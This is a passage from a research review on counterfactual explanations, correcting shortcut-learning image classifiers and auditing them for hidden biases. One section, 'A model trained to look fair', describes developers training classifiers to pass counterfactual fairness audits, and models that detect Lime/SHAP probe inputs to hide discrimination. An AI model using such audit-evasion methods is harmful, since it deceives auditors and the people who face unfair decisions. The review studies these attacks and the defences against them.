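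The four other methods failed more often without true group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps so that a person can pick out the images on which a classifier relies on a shortcut. The original SpRAy paper used a watermark as an example. In the new study, the watermark varied in strength and the rare groups were tiny, and SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions. For the symmetric smile data, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there.

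RR-ClArC was very sensitive to its settings. With SpRAy's labels, it scored 68.8% on the follicles, worse than no correction. With only two validation images per rare group, a setting could also score well by chance. Group DRO, often considered state of the art, improved the students less than Delzer and Bender had expected.

Sidney Bender, the first author of the original CFKD paper, co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent confirmation of CFKD. The CFKD scores for the five versions that also appear in the 2025 paper are identical to the first decimal, so they probably come from the same runs. Other scores changed. On the follicles, DFR's score rose from 73.3% to 82.7%. The uncorrected classifier's score rose from 65.9% to 72.5%, which cut CFKD's gain over it from 18 points to 11.

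### One direction at a time

SCE generates about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on a modern graphics processor, so 1,000 take roughly 14 hours. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, avoid the slow search with Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE). Their method uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to turn an image into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in the space of those lists, ideally one per concept, and an edit moves the image along a single direction:

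$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the image's current amount of concept $k$, and $c_k'$ is the highest or lowest amount in the validation images. A linear approximation of the student determines which of the two to use. A generator then turns $z'$ back into an image. Each direction gives a different counterfactual of the same image and requires one more pass through the generator.

Having a separate direction for each feature matters when correcting a student classifier. Suppose the student relies on both hair colour and sex to recognise blond people. An explainer that changes everything at once turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man. The teacher also labels this image "not blond", so it doesn't help correct the student. Changing only the sex gives a blond man, and if the student labels him "not blond", the team has a false counterfactual from the rarest group.

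The next table compares the two methods. "Errors removed" is the share of the gap to 100% average group accuracy that one round of CFKD closed.

| Data | SCE: per second | DiDAE: per second | SCE: errors removed | DiDAE: errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.02 | 47.8 | 90.6% | 77.0% |
| Hair | 0.02 | 14.3 | 23.4% | 35.5% |
| Slides | 0.02 | 0.35 | 22.2% | 35.0% |

DiDAE would take just over a minute to generate 1,000 counterfactuals for hair and about 48 minutes for the slides, not counting the time to train the generator, which SCE also needs. The clearest improvement is on hair, where an older method that is about as fast but has only one direction per classifier removed just 5.0% of the errors. On the slides, DiDAE's result varied by 10 points between runs and SCE had a single run, so the difference between them may be due to chance. DiDAE's two edits of a slide also mostly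 changed the same thing.

For hair, however, the dictionary consisted of two directions fitted to CelebA's labels for "blond hair" and "male", so the researchers had given DiDAE both the proper feature and the shortcut. The slides are a fairer test of whether DiDAE can find a shortcut without labels, because the researchers learned the slide dictionary from unlabelled images.

### What the teacher has to notice

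A CFKD teacher does not have to recognise the spurious feature. Someone who has never thought about watermarks can still see that a face isn't smiling. In the 2023 experiments, a human teacher did about as well as the trusted network on hair colour, and in 2025 a human teacher repaired the squares classifier. Anyone can judge these tasks, but for tissue slides the teacher has to be a pathologist. A pathologist who shares the classifier's mistake, for example by treating large follicles as growing ones, would approve the false counterfactuals.

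Bad teaching does real damage. When the 2025 team replaced the teacher's verdicts with coin flips, the squares classifier fell to chance.

Most of the published scores come from nearly ideal teaching. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on data without the bias as the teacher, but the 2023 paper acknowledges that anyone who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. The network also evaluated four counterfactuals for each of the 1,000 images in a typical dataset. A person might have to make as many as 4,000 comparisons to do the same, whereas labeling the groups would take 1,000 labels if the person knew which feature to label.

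DiDAE reduces this work by letting the teacher judge a direction once, from a collage of before-and-after pairs. On the squares, this worked as well as judging every picture. On hair, in the run that compared the two approaches, the share of errors removed fell from 32.7% to 20.9%. Judging a whole direction also requires the teacher to recognise what the direction stands for, which CFKD had avoided.

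### Shortcuts left behind

The 2025 paper states that CFKD scales to several spurious features at once, but the team measured only one in each dataset. Delzer and Bender say it is still an open question whether CFKD scales this way. Their own data contained at least two other possible spurious features. SpRAy grouped some slides by a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue, and grouped hair photographs by background colour. Nobody had labelled either feature, so the study does not show whether the corrected classifiers still used them.

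Such accidents are likely when a group is small. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate that an irrelevant yes-or-no feature with even odds has the same value in all $n$ images with probability $2^{1-n}$. For eight images that is 1 in 128, so about eight out of 1,000 independent irrelevant features would have the same value across the group.

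DiDAE can rank a dictionary's directions by how often an edit along each one changes the classifier's answer. For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, the ranking revealed two shortcuts, rail tracks and graffiti. One round of CFKD on the tracks direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, but the groups were defined by class and tracks, so a classifier that still relied on graffiti could have achieved the same score.

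### When reweighting is enough

The 2026 comparison put reweighting methods at a disadvantage. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on images that the student has not seen, but Delzer and Bender used training images so that every method had the same data. For most datasets they used 32 images, and the student already classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. They also applied Group DRO to classifiers that were already trained, although it is normally used to train from the start. Both methods had succeeded in earlier work with hundreds of images in each rare group.

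On the follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR reached 82.7% and CFKD 83.9%. This is effectively a tie, because the test set has only about 150 images, and a single image in a group of 25 changes the four-group average by one point. DFR did better on the worst group (70.8% against 66.7%), and it needs no generator. On the asymmetric slides it was the best method, even with eight images per group. Reweighting is therefore worth trying first when group labels and several dozen counterexamples exist.

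On the squares and smiles data, the 2025 team found that DFR and RR-ClArC improved with more images but still performed worse than CFKD. If the training data contain no counterexamples, as in the most biased hair data of 2023, DFR and Group DRO cannot be used, while CFKD can generate the missing groups.

Some simpler methods also work without group labels. Hackstein and Bender compared CFKD with two of them, balanced batches and focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. With 100 images of the rare class and 1,000 of the other, CFKD scored 89.6% on smiles, compared with 83.3% for focal loss and 77.6% for balanced batches. CFKD's lead was smaller on tissue slides, where it scored 92.0%, compared with 90.6% and 87.8%. With 200 and 6,000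 tissue images, CFKD and balanced batches both scored 91.5%.

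## Biases nobody suspected and models built to hide them

In the comparison of ways to correct a classifier, the researchers knew which shortcut it had learned because they had planted it or picked it out beforehand. A hospital auditor may have only a classifier and a folder of X-rays, with no idea what might be wrong. Explanations that can confirm a suspected bias may not help the auditor find an unsuspected one. Developers who know how the auditor will search can also train a classifier to pass the audit.

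### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each biased training set, they added one of three signals to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they computed a score. For the tag and the "pre-puberty" class, it is

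$$P\big(f(x+\text{tag})=\text{pre-puberty}\;\big|\;f(x)\neq\text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

They called a network biased if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

None of the explanations tested was contrastive. Four methods produced maps of the pixels that mattered most, TCAV measured how sensitive each class was to named concepts, and influence functions ranked the training images by their effect on a prediction.

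The team scored the maps by their visual similarity to a map that highlights only the signal, where 1 means identical. For biased networks and hand X-rays with the tag, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. For the blur, they scored 0.21 or less.

The maps also gave false alarms. On the tagged dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not, so a highlighted tag is hardly evidence that the network uses it.

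For images without the tag, the team compared maps from biased and normal networks, reasoning that a user could not notice the bias if the maps looked alike. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, a weak similarity on the paper's scale. The maps did differ, but an auditor has only one network to examine and so cannot make this comparison. A map of an untagged X-ray also cannot highlight a tag that isn't there.

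TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on its list of concepts, but not the blur. When the list contained only the regions of the hand that radiologists inspect, a statistical test could not distinguish the biased network from the normal one. Influence functions could also mislead by making the biased network look more trustworthy, because its top-ranked training images came from the right class more often than the normal network's did.

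Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Uninformed: normal | Uninformed: biased | Informed: normal | Informed: biased |
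|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The team concludes that no explanation led uninformed people to reject the biased classifier, and that only TCAV led informed people to reject it. The medians support this, but uninformed people who saw pixel maps or TCAV rated the biased classifier a point below the normal one, while those who saw no explanations rated the two equally. Some explanations may have made people more hesitant, although a rating of 3 does not show that anyone spotted the signal.

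### What carries over to contrastive explanations

Pertinent negatives (PNs) can avoid the problem with untagged images because they consist of features that the image lacks. Adding the tag makes a biased network change its answer to "pre-puberty" for more than 85% of the X-rays it had put in other age groups, so for those X-rays the tag meets the condition that a PN must change the class. CDeepEx's grey square worked this way.

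A search is less certain to return the tag. A few adversarial pixels may be a smaller change than the tag, a generator may be unable to draw tags, and CEM's PN may concern a neighbouring age group instead of "pre-puberty". But false alarms should be rarer than with maps. In a normal network, adding the tag gives "pre-puberty" for fewer than 10% of the other X-rays, so a tag that recurs in PNs for that class is much better evidence than one highlighted on a map.

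Pertinent positives (PPs) are parts of the image, so they can show a tag only if the image has one. If the classifier still predicts the same class when given only the tag, this confirms that the tag is enough, which highlighting a region does not do. This doesn't hold if the classifier also gives that class to a blank image, because the tag may then have no effect.

The failure on blur probably applies to both. Blurring a lawn adds no ink to it, and someone who sees a blurred patch of lawn in a PP still has to notice that the blur matters.

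The TCAV result also applies to methods with a fixed list of concepts, such as CEM-MAF and CCE. If a concept is missing from the list, similar concepts may still point to it, as they often did for CCE, but a list of finger joints contains nothing similar to a hospital tag.

### Counterfactuals or sorted images

The people in that study never saw a contrastive explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) showed counterfactual images to people looking for a classifier's biases, and compared these images with a much simpler alternative, ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score.

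They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky's legs are closer to the middle of its body, and Stretchy's are further out. In a narrow range of leg positions, the two animals are equally likely, and there they made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape also correlated with the class, but only where leg position already determined it. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

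The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z=\varphi(x)$ by steps that can all run backwards. Its score is $w\cdot z+b$, so moving $z$ along $w$ and reversing the steps gives a counterfactual:

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The method needs no separate generator, so nothing in the pictures comes from one.

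The study had 240 participants, all with a degree, in three groups of 80. One group saw rows of counterfactuals. Another saw 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The last saw concepts that a program had extracted from the activations, with the matching regions highlighted. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. After excluding 48 people whose written answers were copied or badly confused, the team had these percentages of correct judgements:

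| Attribute | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted images (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted images (p = 0.441). They did help people find the colour bias (p = 0.033), which was the hardest of the three relevant attributes to find in the sorted images. This result matters most for an audit, but it needs repeating because the team had not planned to compare single attributes.

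The counterfactuals also produced more false alarms about the background. The background changed slightly in the pictures, and 12 of the 21 people who noticed judged it relevant. They had some reason to, since changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 3.9% for block shape, and moved the score by nearly as much. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, but a person could hardly know that from a few rows of pictures.

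Sorting images takes almost no effort, so an explanation method should have to outperform it. The studies of CEM, CEM-MAF and CDeepEx compared them only with other explanation methods or with no explanation. However, sorting can reveal a feature only if some of the images contain it.

The study still does not show that people can find a bias they had not thought of, because the questionnaire named all five attributes. Even someone who would never have considered colour had to answer a question about it. The study could have tested whether people notice such biases unprompted by first asking participants to describe the differences in their own words, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the dermatologists.

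In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The ratings that Adebayo and colleagues collected may therefore underestimate how many people noticed the signal. Like the ratings of perceived usefulness in the CEM-MAF study, they only indirectly measure what people found.

### Counterfactuals that no training data support

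Some misleading counterfactuals come from regions where the classifier had no training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual $e$ justified if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified training example $a$ without a change in the classifier's answer:

$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\;\text{ for all }t\in[0,1]$$

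An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket where the classifier predicts the new class but there is no correctly classified training example of that class. To find these pockets, the team sampled many points around an input and linked neighbouring points that had the same predicted class.

The share of test cases with a pocket nearby ranged from 29%, for a support vector machine on housing data, to 81%, for a random forest on criminal reoffending data. A much smaller share of actual explanations fell into one. The team ran three search methods on the cases at greatest risk, where pockets made up at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the explanations were justified. The lowest figure on any dataset was 63%, on a small table of flower measurements. All the data were tables with few columns, so the rates for images could be very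 different.

Most generator-based methods for images rely on realism to avoid such artefacts. Bender and colleagues consider this the wrong priority because they value a crude image that reveals the features a classifier uses over a realistic one that doesn't.

Checking that a counterfactual is justified would not protect an auditor from dataset bias either. Suppose the network with the planted grey square labels a 4 with a square as an 8. One can probably turn that image gradually into one of the training 8s while keeping both the square and the label, which would make the counterfactual justified even though it depends on a spurious feature. The test can separate patterns in the training data from accidents of the classifier, but a dataset bias is itself a pattern in the training data. Discarding every unjustified counterfactual would also be a mistake, because a real applicant who falls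 into a pocket still gets the classifier's decision.

### A model trained to look fair

A developer can also create misleading regions on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, imagine an auditor who uses counterfactuals to check whether a bank treats men and women equally. For each rejected applicant $x$, a search method $\mathcal A$ finds a counterfactual that the model would approve, and its distance from $x$ is the "cost" of getting a loan. The model passes if the average costs are close:

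$$\Big|\,\mathbb E_{\text{women}}\big[d(x,\mathcal A(x))\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{men}}\big[d(x,\mathcal A(x))\big]\Big|\le\tau$$

The team trained each network to pass this test and jointly learned a small change $\delta$ to the input. Starting the search from $x+\delta$ for the men sharply lowers their average cost. In one example, $\delta$ changes a man's age by half a year.

The trick works because common methods find counterfactuals by following a slope. They minimise

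$$\lambda\,(f(x')-1)^2+d(x,x')$$

starting from the applicant's own data. The training shapes the network so that the slope from $x$ leads to a distant solution and the slope from $x+\delta$ leads to a near one.

Across four search methods and two datasets, $\delta$ made the change needed for approval about 2 to 20 times smaller for the favoured group. The largest effect was in data on violent crime, where the protected group was communities with a Black majority. The network looked fair because the average change needed was 35.7 for these communities and 35.3 for the others, but with $\delta$ the average for the others was 1.8. A search with the same two size penalties as CEM was harder to exploit, but $\delta$ still cut the change needed by about half on both datasets. Most of the manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, though accuracy on the crime data fell from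 81.2% to 77.9% for the network built against this search.

Slack and colleagues measure the distance of the counterfactuals found with $\delta$ from the original input. These closer counterfactuals were therefore always available, but the auditor's search returned ones on average 20 times further away. A method that guaranteed the nearest counterfactual would have exposed the difference, so Günther and colleagues' distinction between a nearest counterfactual and one from a local search has a practical use here. Checking for realism would not have helped, because on the crime data the counterfactuals found with $\delta$ looked more realistic than the others.

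Adding random noise to the starting point cut the advantage on the crime data from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, and the network trained against this defence was only 75.3% accurate. Searching over fewer columns and requiring a smaller network also helped. The attack assumes the developer knows which search method the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues leave open whether it works against a different one.

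It is less clear that these networks discriminate. The training objective does not stop women from benefiting from the same $\delta$, and the main results include the reduced cost only for the favoured group. The unequal treatment may consist of telling only men about the half-year.

A dishonest bank may be able to hide bias without retraining its model. If several counterfactuals are valid, it can choose one that leaves out sex or ethnicity, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns. The paper also notes that one cannot completely rule out "fairwashing", or using explanations to make a model look fairer than it is.

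Developers have manipulated other kinds of explanation too. Lime and the similar method SHAP test a model on altered inputs that often look unlike real data. A model can detect these inputs and give fair outputs for them while discriminating against real people. PPs look vulnerable to the same trick, since an application with most of its entries blanked out is easy to detect. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, counts such manipulation among the most significant findings in its field. It cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

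### Ranking suspects from a classifier's errors

For models that weren't built to hide their biases, the harder problem is still knowing which biases to look for. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) uses a classifier's mistakes to produce a ranked list of possible biases. The method needs images with ordinary class labels but no labels for the bias.

It splits the network's activations into a few recurring concepts per class, so nobody has to supply a list. For each misclassified image, it moves the activations one step towards the correct label, which resembles CCE's search for a correction. Let $M$ be the images of a class that the network missed and $F$ the images that it wrongly put in that class. If $I_k$ is 1 when concept $k$ is present, and $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the activations before and after the step, the concept's score is

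$$S_k=\frac12\left(\frac1{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big[I_k(a_i')-I_k(a_i)\big]+\frac1{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\big[I_k(a_i)-I_k(a_i')\big]\right)$$

A concept scores high if the correction adds it to missed images and removes it from wrongly included ones. The reasoning is that a waterbird the network missed still has a waterbird's body, so the image probably lacked the usual watery background. But if reeds hide most of the bird, the correction may add the body instead, and a legitimate feature would then be flagged as a possible bias.

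Vitry and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with known biases. In Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, concepts that scored above 0.55 consisted mostly of background. Suppressing them raised accuracy on the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA hair colour, but fell or barely changed on coloured digits.

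The threshold of 0.55 also produces false positives. Digit networks trained without a colour bias still had one or two concepts above it on average, out of as many as 80. Suppressing these concepts lowered average worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the images used for the audit, although Vitry and colleagues write that the method does not hallucinate bias.

The study had no participants, so it does not show that people can find an unknown bias with the method. Someone has to look at the image patches for each suspect concept and decide what they have in common. For "blond", the patches for one suspect concept show long blond hair. The team thinks this concept may represent length, which would be a bias, but it could also represent colour, which the classifier should use. In Sixt and colleagues' study, participants did worse than chance with concepts from a similar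 decomposition, though the display was different.

The method also depends on the network making mistakes that reveal its biases. If nearly every waterbird in the audit images is on water, the network may make too few errors to show that it relies on the background.

### What makes a photograph private

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, published in December 2025, looked for biases in labels that are a matter of opinion, namely whether a photograph is private or public. Their method, DeX, uses one AI model to describe a photograph and another to reduce the description to tags, such as "woman" and "romantic moment". It then subtracts up to three tags from the numbers that represent the image:

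$$\hat x=x-e_c$$

where $e_c$ is the direction for the chosen tags. If the classifier's answer changes from "private" to "public", those tags form a counterfactual explanation. The tags come from the image itself, so the method avoids a fixed list, but it can miss whatever the description or the tags leave out. For a photograph of six people around a table, the tags included chairs and cups but no people.

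DeX found a counterfactual for 99.4% of the correctly classified private images in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92% of those in VISPR. Baia and Cavallaro also tried 200 random changes per image. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, these flipped the predicted class for 3% of the PrivacyAlert images and 26% of the VISPR images, so even a fairly confident flip on VISPR is not always evidence about the tags.

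To look for biases, Baia and Cavallaro grouped the explanations by topic. Those for VISPR covered documents, cars, phones and people at events, while those for PrivacyAlert were mostly about nudity, sexual content and intimate moments. They call this a thematic bias. Nudity is a good reason to call a photograph private, so it is not a spurious feature, but a classifier trained on PrivacyAlert may miss other kinds of private images, such as a photographed passport. Baia and Cavallaro did not test this or try to correct the dataset.

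They also had no participants, and the paper describes PrivacyAlert as the more explicit of the two datasets. Grouping the tags of all the private images, without any counterfactuals, might have revealed the same theme. This grouping would be the equivalent of Sixt and colleagues' sorted images.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) came closer to having people discover something unexpected. A panel of technical, medical and social experts examined generated pictures of the features that influenced classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays. According to the paper, the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed. The researchers had not planted these associations, so they could not tell how many others the panel overlooked.
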